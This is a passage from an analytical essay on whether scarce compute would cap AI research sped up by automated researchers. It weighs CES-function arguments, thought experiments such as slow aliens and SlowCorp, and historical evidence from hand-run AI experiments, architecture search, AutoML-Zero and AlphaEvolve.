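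If the only computer were an abacus, an extra researcher would be proportionally very valuable, because they could do calculations by hand. The CES function leaves this out because it treats compute and labour as separate quantities that can't turn into each other. The absolute gain would still be far too small to help, since a thousand people with pencils would have about a ten-trillionth of the computing power of a single chip.

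### A company of slow aliens

Greenblatt's comment also gives a milder example, which avoids most of these problems because neither input is nearly absent. In it, a company has all of OpenAI's resources, but its only employees are aliens whose brains work ten times slower than ours. The best of them is about as good a researcher as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guessed that this company would progress perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI, partly because of the aliens' speed and partly because of their ability.

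He then argued that if making the staff that much worse would slow progress tenfold, making it correspondingly better should speed progress up by a similar amount. A company whose employees all thought ten times faster than OpenAI's, and were all as good as OpenAI's best researcher, should progress perhaps ten times as fast or more. He thought it would be surprising if the benefits of better thinking stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's staff. He found a hundredfold gain very plausible with superhuman ability and much greater speed.

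The example has to keep the aliens' chips the same as ours. If everybody on Earth were ten times slower, chip designers and manufacturers would be slower too, and the companies would soon have less compute. The aliens' managers also can't make up for the aliens' slowness by hiring ten times as many of them.

Davidson answered on behalf of a sceptic with a more careful version of the compute bottleneck, in which thinking is complemented by near-frontier experiments rather than by compute in general. Each of these experiments uses a sizeable fraction, say 1%, of the compute of the largest current training run. The aliens would have compute for many more of them than they had time to code, so they would never ask for more chips. Human researchers ask for more all the time, so we can tell that we aren't in the aliens' position. A sceptic could point to this demand as evidence that better thinking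 helps a lot up to our level and not much beyond it, even if that would be a strange coincidence.

Davidson then partly gave up this defence, because he thought more compute probably would help the aliens. They could use it to search automatically through many network designs and to run every experiment at a large scale instead of starting small. Evolution produced intelligent brains through trial and error on an enormous scale, with almost no thinking. He called the alien example probably the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments, though not a devastating one, because defenders of that version could insist that the aliens would have no use for more compute.

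The concession is about whether compute stays useful when thinking is scarce. It doesn't establish Greenblatt's symmetry. In the simple CES function with equal elasticities today, progress as slow as the aliens' can go with quite different gains in the other direction:

| | Cut in labour that slows progress tenfold | Speedup from increasing labour by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.4 | 32-fold | 3.2 times |
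| ρ = −0.2 | 48-fold | 4.8 times |
| ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 100-fold | 10 times |

The symmetry is exact only for Cobb–Douglas, which has no ceiling. A sceptic who favours a ρ of −0.4 can agree that the aliens would be ten times slower and still expect the mirror-image improvement to speed us up only 3.2 times. He doesn't have to claim that more chips would be useless to the aliens, because the formula gives them a 13% gain from doubling their compute, compared with 38% for us.

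Greenblatt's intuition about the aliens is therefore compatible with a low ceiling. His argument does rule out the crudest form of scepticism, the view that labour has mattered a great deal up to now but that adding more beyond today's level would make no difference. A CES function has such a sharp corner only if the inputs are perfect complements.

### Other ways to get a limit

Both men tried to find a better model for the sceptic. In the one Greenblatt suggested, more compute always speeds up research, while better thinking multiplies the pace by a factor that eventually stops growing, however much compute there is. This might happen if there were a best possible way to design an experiment, and if many small experiments were always worse than a few big ones. Bob would then be slow because he was far below the maximum factor, while today's researchers might be close to it. Greenblatt found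 the model somewhat plausible, but he thought it a bit wild that extra labour would eventually be worth nothing if a company kept increasing compute and labour together.

Davidson didn't think that was so far-fetched. Larger stocks of compute go with larger training runs, and researchers might learn nothing about the largest run from an experiment a billionth of its size. At some point, nobody might be able to design a better experiment either. But he agreed that neither limit was likely to matter before research had sped up tenfold.

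A comment further down the thread gives a reason to doubt that labour would lose its value. If the chips themselves get faster, researchers have to react faster to keep them busy, so quick thinking becomes more valuable. The comment's example is a physically impossible computer that finishes almost any experiment in under a nanosecond. To make full use of it, a researcher would have to understand each result and write the next experiment within a nanosecond.

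Davidson's own suggestion was about time rather than the quantity of compute. Many experiments have to happen one after another, because each depends on the last, and no amount of hardware can shorten a run beyond some point. He represented this roughly as:

Progress per week = log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5)

where L is labour and E is the number of near-frontier experiments. As long as research effort (the product on the right) is well below 1,000, doubling it nearly doubles the extra progress it brings. Far above 1,000, each doubling adds only the same fixed amount. Taken literally, the formula gives some progress even with no researchers and no experiments, so we have to subtract log(1000) before comparing speeds.

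The result then depends on where research is today. If today's effort is 1,000, a tenfold cut makes progress about seven times slower, while a tenfold increase makes it only 3.5 times faster. A thousandfold increase makes it ten times faster, but increasing effort that much with a fixed number of experiments would take a million times the labour. If today's effort is 10, a tenfold increase makes progress 9.6 times faster and a hundredfold increase makes it 70 times faster. The model has no strict ceiling, and it limits future progress only if someone chooses the constant so that returns to effort start to diminish just above today's level.

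That was one of Davidson's objections. He said you have to cherry-pick the constant to get a large gain from the slow aliens to OpenAI but a small one from OpenAI to superintelligence. He also pointed out that the same formula would imply that other sciences reach a size beyond which expanding research is pointless, which he said has never happened. Still, he expected waiting for experiments to slow research to some extent, and evidence that compute and labour can replace each other doesn't rule out that kind of delay.

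### Are we the slow aliens?

Greenblatt later developed the alien example with the forecaster Eli Lifland. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
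| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp does in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects a speedup of at least 10 times, and his best guess is about 20.

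He made the two steps comparable on purpose. Large teams lose more to coordination than small ones, so he gave SlowCorp only five times fewer people than NormalCorp but gave AutomatedCorp 50 times more. With the coordination losses he assumes, each of those changes is worth a factor of about three. The steps still differ, because people need time to get started and so do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, which may matter more than AutomatedCorp raising everyone else to the level of its best.

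If we ignore quality, effective labour grows by a factor of about 150 to 160 at each step, from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Under Cobb–Douglas, SlowCorp is about 12 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is about 13 times faster, which is close to Greenblatt's minimum guesses. With ρ at −0.4 and equal elasticities at NormalCorp, SlowCorp is 37 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is only four times faster. A sceptic can therefore expect SlowCorp to be even slower than Greenblatt does and still expect little speedup from automation.

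Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection and illustrate it with a farm. Wheat needs both land and water, so a farm with a hundredth of its water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times the water wouldn't help much. AI companies might be in the same position if they have already balanced their spending on compute and salaries. Greenblatt and Lifland give two reasons to doubt that this matters much. First, compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input obviously becoming a bottleneck. Second, AI companies can't buy much faster or much better employees at any price, so there is nothing special about their current level of thinking.

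The more negative ρ is, the more of a coincidence it would be for compute and labour to be balanced today. The two count as balanced here if a 1% increase in either one raises progress by at least 0.1%. At ρ = −1, the ratio of compute to labour can vary only 81-fold while they stay balanced. At ρ = −0.4 it can vary almost 60,000-fold, and at ρ = −0.2 more than three-billion-fold. So the lower a sceptic sets the ceiling, the narrower the range in which today's companies have to be. Choice explains part of the coincidence, since a company will keep buying whichever input brings more progress for its money. But a company can choose only how many researchers it hires, not how fast they think.

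Greenblatt then asks readers to suppose they don't know whether they are the slow ones. Aliens 50 times slower than us, with our compute, could ask the same question about their own future, and our NormalCorp would be something like their AutomatedCorp. He argues that we should therefore make about the same guess for the step from their speed to ours as for the step from ours to AutomatedCorp's. Only a detailed understanding of how research works, or an experiment that varied the labour, would justify treating the two steps differently, and he doubts that anyone can get that understanding without the experiment.

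The CES function suggests another way to tell. With ρ at −0.4, 1% more compute would add about 0.5% to NormalCorp's pace but only about 0.12% to SlowCorp's. A company that knew how much a little more compute helped would therefore know roughly where it was on the curve. Davidson used the same evidence in his reply about the aliens, and it is only as good as our knowledge of those gains. Settling the question also requires a value of ρ, because the measurement shows a company's current position but not how quickly the benefits of extra labour would fall from there.

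One reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that people can't really imagine SlowCorp. It has 625,000 chips for every researcher, and nobody today would know what to do with them. It also couldn't finish an ordinary large training run, since those take more than a week. The reader thought SlowCorp would fail mostly because AI companies have built their methods around today's ratio of thinking to compute. If researchers had always been this scarce, companies would have designed training runs to finish in a day and automated much more of the routine tuning.

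That makes the intuition about SlowCorp a poor guide to AutomatedCorp. Part of SlowCorp's slowness would come from using the wrong methods, and AutomatedCorp has 50 years of thinking to find the right ones. So the speedup at AutomatedCorp wouldn't equal the slowdown at SlowCorp. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that had developed under its own conditions, and the reader admitted to having no idea how fast that company would be. The same problem applies to Bob, whom we tend to picture alone in a data centre built for thousands of people.

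In the same discussion, Davidson asked what would have happened if compute had grown as it did but nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. He thought the extra compute might have stopped helping, because there wouldn't have been enough people to plan so many small experiments. Greenblatt replied that the computers could have done much of the planning, by searching through a huge range of designs or by imitating evolution. Davidson agreed that this changed things, but he couldn't think of an equivalent for a company with plenty of thinking and hardly any compute.

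## What can researchers achieve with very little compute?

Some of the first AI researchers had almost no computing power. In 1948 Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne devised a chess program. It examined every legal move and every reply, gave points for things like captured pieces and the safety of the king, and chose the move with the best score. The program was too complex for any computer of the time, so in 1952 Turing carried out its steps by hand in a game against the computer scientist Alick Glennie. Each move took him up to half an hour, and the program lost in 29 moves.

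Turing could devise the program without a computer, but he would have needed one to improve it. To find out whether a bishop should count for more points, he would have had to play many games with each value, and one game of that length could take 14 hours. The game he did play was also a poor test, because he didn't always follow the program's rules. Programmers discovered this when they rebuilt the program in 2012 and it kept choosing different moves. Turing had departed from the rules on the first move, probably because another opening looked obviously better.

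Donald Michie had no computer readily available in 1961, so he chose a small game, noughts and crosses. He and Roger Chambers built a machine that learned to play it, using 304 matchboxes, one for each layout of the grid that the machine might face. Each box held coloured beads that stood for possible moves. On the machine's turn, Michie shook the box for the current layout and played whichever bead rolled to the front. If the machine won the game, he put back each bead it had used with three more of the same colour. If it lost, he took those beads away, so bad moves became rarer. After about twenty games against Michie, who played perfectly, the machine consistently drew.

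Michie's machine was an early example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward and punishment. A person did all of the machine's work by hand, so a second person with a second set of boxes could have doubled the number of games. But chess has too many positions for any number of helpers to build a box for each one. Michie got a result with almost no compute because he chose a small enough problem.

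### Thirty-three years of ideas on a 1989 network

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) and took three days to learn from 7,291 small images on a workstation. Training took very roughly 60 billion operations, or about 250,000 a second. That rate is a few million times faster than the abacus, but a modern AI chip is four billion times faster than the workstation was.

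In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network to see how much the next 33 years of ideas would have improved it. The original images are probably lost, so he made similar ones from a later collection. With the 1989 methods, the network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. A modern way of scoring errors and a modern optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) reduced the number of misread digits to 72. Shifting the training images by a pixel, which gave the network more variety to learn from, reduced it to 43. Changes to the network itself, mainly "dropout", which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced it to 32.

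Karpathy used ideas from the next three decades to remove about 60% of a 1989 network's errors, then ran out of easy improvements. A miniature Transformer for images did no better, and many other inventions help only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed more computing power to make further progress.

Even Karpathy's improvements required more compute. The final version trained for almost four times as long as the original, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the old workstation. Training all five versions there would have taken about four weeks, and Karpathy already knew which ideas were likely to work. Someone who had to discover those ideas would have needed many more runs.

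He also tried seven times as many labelled images. This cut the errors from 82 to 54 with the old methods, and from 32 to 24 with the new ones. People can label images without a computer, but training on the extra images takes more compute. The run with the old methods processed about thirty times as many images as the original, so it would have taken the workstation three months.

Karpathy's result may not be the best achievable with so little compute. He was one person trying a handful of ideas, borrowed from a field that had spent the previous 33 years moving to larger networks. A thousand researchers who had spent that time on networks with ten thousand parameters might have found tricks that nobody has looked for. Still, the exercise shows how little of modern AI research transfers to a machine that small. Karpathy noted that the overall recipe had barely changed since 1989, while the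 networks had become about a million times larger.

### How much compute did past discoveries need?

Current models rely on ideas that researchers found with much less compute than AI companies have now. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers described their training in detail. He considered only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

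The Transformer needed about 4 × 10^19 operations, including the variants that its inventors tried and rejected. One H100 chip running at full speed would take 11 hours. Counting through Barnett's catalogue gives the number of innovations that fit under various caps:

| Cap on operations per innovation | Time for one H100 at full speed | Innovations under the cap (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 17 minutes | 9 |
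| 10^19 | 3 hours | 11 |
| 10^20 | 28 hours | 14 |
| 10^21 | 12 days | 18 |
| 10^22 | 4 months | 24 |
| 10^23 | 3 years | 29 |
| 10^24 | 32 years | 36 |

Barnett points out that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures.

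Most of the nine innovations under the lowest cap are ways of spreading a model over many chips. The nine took few operations to test, but seven of them used hardware equivalent to between 5 and 480 H100s. Of the other 27 innovations, the one that took the least compute needed 2 × 10^18 operations, which would take the man with the abacus about 600 billion years.

The table probably overstates what researchers can achieve with little compute. Barnett could count only published experiments, so he missed the unpublished failures. He also left out most of the later work that checked whether an innovation held up in larger models. And he started from a list of ideas that had already worked in two very large models. A company with eight chips in 2017 could have invented the Transformer, but it would have had hundreds of other promising papers to choose from and no way to test them at scale.

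Researchers also tend to use whatever compute they have, which creates the opposite bias. In Barnett's data, the number of operations used to develop a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. Discoveries that need little compute may be running out, or richer laboratories may just run bigger experiments. Barnett notes that researchers short of compute would use smaller models and stop unpromising runs sooner.

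A contest that Stanford University launched in 2017 suggests how much more compute training can use than it needs. Entrants competed to train a standard image-recognition network as quickly or cheaply as possible. On a single Google AI chip, engineering work cut the best time from twelve and a half hours to under three, saving nearly four fifths of the compute. The winners mostly used techniques that researchers already knew about but hadn't bothered to implement. It's much less clear that the same engineers could have cut the remaining compute by another four fifths the next year.

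### Ideas that pay off only in large models

A company with little compute might find a good idea and still gain little from it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 improved the efficiency of models of different sizes. They took a small modern Transformer, removed its newer features one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made small models 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

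Gundlach and colleagues tested each design at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size, while the newer features helped about equally at every size. When they extended these trends to the compute used for a typical notable model of 2023, they got a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule, a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

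Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, which take an H100 ten seconds, everything the field learned in eleven years would make a company only about 20 times as efficient. Companies that kept buying chips became thousands of times as efficient. Better hardware would have helped the small-scale company more than the new ideas, since Gundlach and colleagues credit ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, with a factor of 32.

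A researcher's value therefore depends on how much compute the company will later use for training, as well as on how much is available for experiments. The apparent rate of progress also depends on which older design is the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers that share one further improvement seems to gain about 63% in efficiency every year compared with the LSTM, even though the later models would involve no new discoveries. The series' advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at a factor of two.

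Gundlach and colleagues also worry that a company without the chips for large tests would overlook ideas of this kind. The Transformer is weak evidence for that worry, because it came from experiments that used fairly little compute and was already much better than the LSTM in them. Gundlach and colleagues could see its lead growing in models of at most 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Small experiments can reveal an idea that helps large models more than small ones, as long as it improves predictably with scale.

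The Chinchilla rule is a better example. OpenAI researchers published an earlier rule in 2020 that worked well at the sizes they tested but wasted compute at larger ones. Google DeepMind corrected it two years later with experiments that, by Barnett's estimate, took about 10^23 operations, over 2,500 times as many as the Transformer needed. But the small size of the 2020 experiments was only one cause of the mistake. The OpenAI team also left some parameters out of its count and kept the warm-up phase of training at a fixed length, and more careful thinking could have caught both errors.

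The Transformer's lead may not keep growing as Gundlach and colleagues suppose. As Epoch AI points out, their estimate for 2023 extends the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond their largest LSTM runs, and better-tuned LSTMs might have done better. It's hard to settle how much research depends on compute without larger tests, but after talking to Gundlach, Epoch AI's writer got the impression that the team didn't have the compute to run them.

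Epoch AI also thinks that better training data may explain much of the progress that people attribute to algorithms. This would help a company with many researchers and few chips if its staff could improve the data by hand. But one of the most effective techniques is distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, so someone has to train the larger model first. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

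### Could enough people do the sums by hand?

Training a neural network is only arithmetic, so in principle people could do it by hand. At the speed of an abacus, one person would need about 20,000 years to train LeCun's 1989 network, and a staff of 1,000 would need 20 years. Adding more people would help only up to a point, because training adjusted the network's parameters 167,693 times and each adjustment depended on the one before. If it took an hour to pass the results around after each adjustment, training would last 19 years however many people took part. They would also have to follow the procedure more strictly than Turing did in his chess game.

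Hand calculation removes the ceiling only in the limit of unlimited labour, so the ceiling holds for any workforce that could exist. NormalCorp, the imaginary company with 4,000 researchers and 10 million H100s, has chips that perform about 10^22 operations a second, while a person with an abacus performs one every ten seconds. To double its compute by hand, NormalCorp would need 10^23 people, or 25 billion billion times its present staff. If ρ is −0.4 and the elasticities are equal, a millionfold increase in labour would take it about 99% of the way to its ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace. More labour would then add almost nothing until the staff had grown another ten-trillionfold or so, when the human calculators would begin to add noticeably to its compute.

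Replacing the people with AI systems that do the arithmetic themselves makes this worse. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one word, so it would need at least that many to write down the answer to a sum that a chip can do in one operation.

### Can better methods get round the shortage?

Researchers who are short of chips can change how they do research, rather than only trying to do the chips' work themselves. Chad Jones's explanation is that long-run estimates of σ are higher because such changes take time. A factory's new workers at first have to share machines that its owners chose for a smaller workforce, and output hardly rises until people invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines.

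Switching between research methods can remove a ceiling on output. Suppose one method needs an hour of chip time and an hour of thinking for each result. Another needs a tenth of the chip time but ten times the thinking, another a hundredth of the chip time and a hundred times the thinking, and so on. Each method uses chips and thinking in a fixed ratio, so a company that stuck to one would gain nothing from extra researchers without more chips. But if a company using the first method got 100 times the thinking and kept the same chips, it could switch to the second and get ten times as many results. If it can always switch to a further method as its thinking grows, its output follows the Cobb–Douglas function, which has no ceiling.

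Once researchers reach the end of the list of methods, compute again limits how many results they can produce. If no method can produce a result with less than a thousandth of an hour of chip time, an hour of chip time can never yield more than 1,000 results. Jones's hypothesis explains why the limit might be higher than it looks, but it gives no reason to think the list is endless.

Davidson makes a related argument in his Forethought note, but about different routes to better AI rather than versions of the same method. He calls the CES function with ρ below 0 a "weakest link" model, because one stalled input holds back overall progress. He thinks a "strongest link" model may be more accurate, because AI companies have several ways to make progress and need only one of them to work. They might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, improve the scaffolding (the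 software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), or use each model to produce better training data for the next. These routes would have different values of ρ, and companies would end up taking whichever one made the best use of abundant thinking.

Suppose, for example, that the usual route has a ρ of −0.4 and a ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace. A second route follows Cobb–Douglas but would now give only 1% of today's progress, so nobody uses it. Once labour had grown about 300,000-fold, the second route would overtake the usual one, and progress would then have no ceiling. An economist studying today's companies would see only the usual route and would wrongly predict a ceiling.

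The argument needs at least one route that keeps improving with more thinking. Davidson names candidates, but he doesn't show that any has a ρ of 0 or above. Epoch AI is sceptical and asks why, if large improvements that need no extra training compute are easy to find, researchers haven't already found them. A supporter of fast progress could answer that nobody has tried with a million brilliant researchers, and Epoch AI accepts that it can't rule this out.

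Both arguments are fairly convincing when compute is scarce but not nearly absent. With a billionth of its compute, NormalCorp could still run the original Transformer experiments in about a month and a half. It would give up large models and miss ideas that only work in them, but its researchers would have plenty to do. They could look for the most informative small experiments, and each improvement in their methods would let them run more experiments.

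With only an abacus, there's almost nothing left to reorganise. The man with the abacus performs about three million operations a year. The smallest training runs in the comparison of Transformers and LSTMs took around 10^13 operations, so one of them would take him three million years. The routes on Davidson's list don't help either, because they all start from a trained model or an experiment that somebody can run. Even if the neglected route in the example existed and still followed Cobb–Douglas, cutting compute by a factor of 10^16 would slow progress on it to a ten-billionth of today's pace. Getting back to today's pace would take 10^20 times today's labour.

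Researchers with very little compute could still make one kind of software progress by finding more efficient ways to do the same mathematics. Thirteen of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue are of this kind. They use less time or memory than older methods, or divide the work better between chips, and researchers can prove on paper, without training anything, that the results will match. A company with an abacus could prove that some calculation takes half as many steps as people had thought, but it couldn't find out whether a network built on that calculation would learn anything useful.

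## What can compute achieve with very few researchers?

Davidson thought that Bob, the lone slow researcher with all of today's chips, would have no use for more experimental compute. That is true if Bob has to invent, code and interpret every experiment himself. But with very little thought, he could also use the chips to train a much larger model by a method that already works, or to run an automated search for better methods, though only the search would count as software progress.

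### A larger model from a known recipe

Training a larger model would help Bob a lot, but only once. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute, so Bob could make his final run about ten times larger if he gave up all other uses of compute. At Epoch AI's best guess for the pace of software progress, this would help about as much as a year of better algorithms. He would then have no idle chips left, so his next model would be no better unless he bought more chips or trained it for longer.

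Bob would gladly pay for more chips, because twice as many would let him train a model with twice the compute. Davidson's claim was about compute for experiments, so this doesn't refute it. AI in Bob's world could keep getting more capable for as long as he could buy chips, with almost no software progress. But even a known recipe needs some thought, because somebody has to keep the run going, and a recipe that works at one size can waste compute at another, as OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data did.

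### How automated search works

With a fast computer, for example, Turing could have automated the choice of how many points each piece was worth in his chess program. He would have started by defining a *search space*, the set of everything the computer may try, such as every value from 0 to 10 for each kind of piece. The computer picks one combination of values, called a *candidate*, and plays it against other candidates. Its *score* is the number of games it wins. In the *selection* step, the computer keeps the candidates with the best scores and makes new ones by changing them slightly. Then it repeats the process.

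Turing might have needed an afternoon to set this up, and the computer could then have played for years. But it could only have adjusted the values he listed. If he hadn't thought of giving points for king safety, the search would never have added them.

### Searching for better networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) at Google used a search of this kind to design neural networks that recognise images. Each layer of such a network slides small filters over the picture. The search chose the height, width and number of filters in each layer from four options each, which makes 64 combinations per layer. A 15-layer network therefore has about 10^27 possible designs, before counting the different ways to connect the layers. Another neural network proposed the designs and learned from their scores, while 800 chips each trained and tested one design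 at a time.

After 12,800 candidates, the search produced a network that misread 3.65% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The best human design of a similar kind misread 3.74%, although Zoph and Le list a newer human design that misread only 3.46%. Two surveys differ on how long the search ran. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks on the 800 chips and *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days, so the search used between 31 and 61 years of chip time.

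That search used very little compute by current standards. An H100 is over 200 times as fast as the chips it ran on, so ten million H100s could do the same arithmetic in under a second if it could all run in parallel. Bob could run far larger searches than anyone has tried on this problem, so the old results may understate what he could achieve.

They also leave out much of the human work. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used 450 chips for about a week to test 20,000 designs. The resulting AmoebaNet-A was the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs. But people had already fixed the network's overall structure and chosen a list of common operations, which the search used only to fill in two small modules. People then decided how large to make the final network.

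Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much better sophisticated search methods were than random search. They picked network designs at random and stopped training the weak ones early. On CIFAR-10, their best network misclassified 2.85% of the images, against 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method, and the two were also nearly equal on a language task. Another method, DARTS, did somewhat better. Evolution had beaten random search in the earlier AmoebaNet experiments, but there every random design was trained in full, which wastes compute on bad ones.

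Random picking can do this well only if the search space is full of good designs, and people had built it that way, so the people who chose the options deserve much of the credit for the automated discoveries. Researchers also reduced the hardware needed for comparable searches from hundreds of chips to one within two years. In that case thinking replaced compute, which is the opposite of the substitution Bob needs.

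### Starting from almost nothing

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove most of the human help. Their search started with empty programs and built them up from 65 mathematical operations, most of them taught in school. Good programs are rare in such a space. Even for a task as simple as fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method. The search therefore relied on evolution, copying the better programs and changing them at random.

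The main experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, or 137 years of processor time. At the speeds Real and colleagues quote, this is enough to try roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs. The best program could tell two kinds of CIFAR-10 image apart with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed two-layer network. The search reinvented several known techniques, including adding noise to the images and combining parameters from different stages of training. That is impressive for a search that began with nothing, but the result was still far behind the field. The search space couldn't even express convolution, the sliding-filter technique that LeCun's 1989 network used.

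Real and colleagues also varied the compute and the human contribution separately, which makes their work a small-scale test of Bob's situation. They compared a plain evolutionary search with one to which they had added four improvements: exchanging programs between processors, skipping duplicates, using a second kind of training data and stopping weak candidates early.

| Processor cores | Accuracy of plain search | Accuracy of improved search | Plain searches that beat a hand-designed network | Improved searches that beat it |
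|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0% | 70.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 71.4% | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 70.3% | 73.8% | 0% | 53% |

A hundred times the compute improved the plain search by 0.3 percentage points and the search with the four ideas by 3.3. With those ideas, the search did about as well on ten cores as the plain search did on a thousand. In an easier version of the task, with a smaller search space, most of the same ideas were worth only about a tenfold increase in compute. Compute alone also helped more there, raising the share of plain searches that beat a basic linear method from 1% with one core to 26% with a hundred.

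So compute can slowly produce better algorithms with little extra thought, but good ideas made the compute much more productive. Complements behave this way, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate ρ, because accuracy on a small task doesn't measure the pace of research.

People also had to repair the results. Some evolved programs calculated their learning rate, which sets how much a network changes after each example, from an unrelated quantity that happened to have the right value on the small test images. On full-size images the value was wrong, and accuracy dropped sharply. Researchers had to read the code, find the coincidence and replace the quantity with a number they could adjust. Bob would face this problem with every promising result. Scoring candidates on small models would give him tricks that work only in small models, but he could test far fewer on large ones.

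### When a language model proposes the changes

Random changes are nearly always bad, so most of the compute in these searches goes to worthless candidates. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to suggest changes instead. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. The system then shows a language model some earlier programs with their scores, and the model proposes an edit. The evaluator runs the edited program, and if the score is promising, the system adds it to the collection of programs from which later edits start.

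AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It sped up another piece of code, which runs a finished model, by 32%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's data centres.

Of these gains, only the 1% saving directly reduces the compute needed to train a model. If software progress cuts that compute tenfold a year, a 1% saving equals about a day and a half of progress. The better scheduling rule gives Google more usable compute, and the 32% speedup makes serving customers cheaper. But Novikov and colleagues report that the search for faster training code took days, while engineers would have needed months. A company could run many such searches, though each one leaves less waste for the next to remove.

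AlphaEvolve's language model does cognitive labour when it reads code, recalls relevant techniques and proposes a change, so AlphaEvolve shouldn't count as compute working without researchers. If Bob had it, he would no longer be the only researcher. The quality of this labour also affects the results. An earlier system, FunSearch, used small language models and needed millions of suggestions, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. When Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to a small model, it did worse at finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

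Later systems divide the work in the same way. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data, but a programmer still begins by supplying instructions, example code and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Bob thinks so slowly that such work could take him years.

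### Evolution, the search without a researcher

Biological evolution had no researcher. The search space was every possible genome, each animal was a candidate, and its score was the number of its surviving offspring. As Davidson pointed out, this search was enough to produce intelligent brains.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gives the best-known estimate of the compute needed to repeat evolution, about 10^41 operations. Her calculation covers roughly a billion years, starting with the first animals that had neurons. It assumes about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a brain like a tiny worm's, performing around 10,000 operations a second. NormalCorp, the imaginary company with ten million H100s, would need about 300 billion years to do that much computation.

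The true figure could be much lower, because evolution didn't select for intelligence directly. An engineer could, or could start from a modern neural network. But such shortcuts come from thinking, which Bob lacks. The true figure could also be higher, because the estimate covers only the animals' brains, and somebody would also have to design and simulate the world they lived in. Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck, and its success on Earth doesn't rule this out, because only a planet where it succeeded would have anyone to make the calculation.

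### Are the two extremes symmetrical?

Compute and researchers could in principle replace each other, since people could do the chips' arithmetic by hand and chips could simulate the evolution of intelligence, but neither is remotely practical.

Short of those limits, Bob can immediately use extra chips to train a larger model or widen a search, whereas the abacus company can't complete even the smallest useful training run by adding researchers. Labour may still be a hard bottleneck for Bob's software progress.

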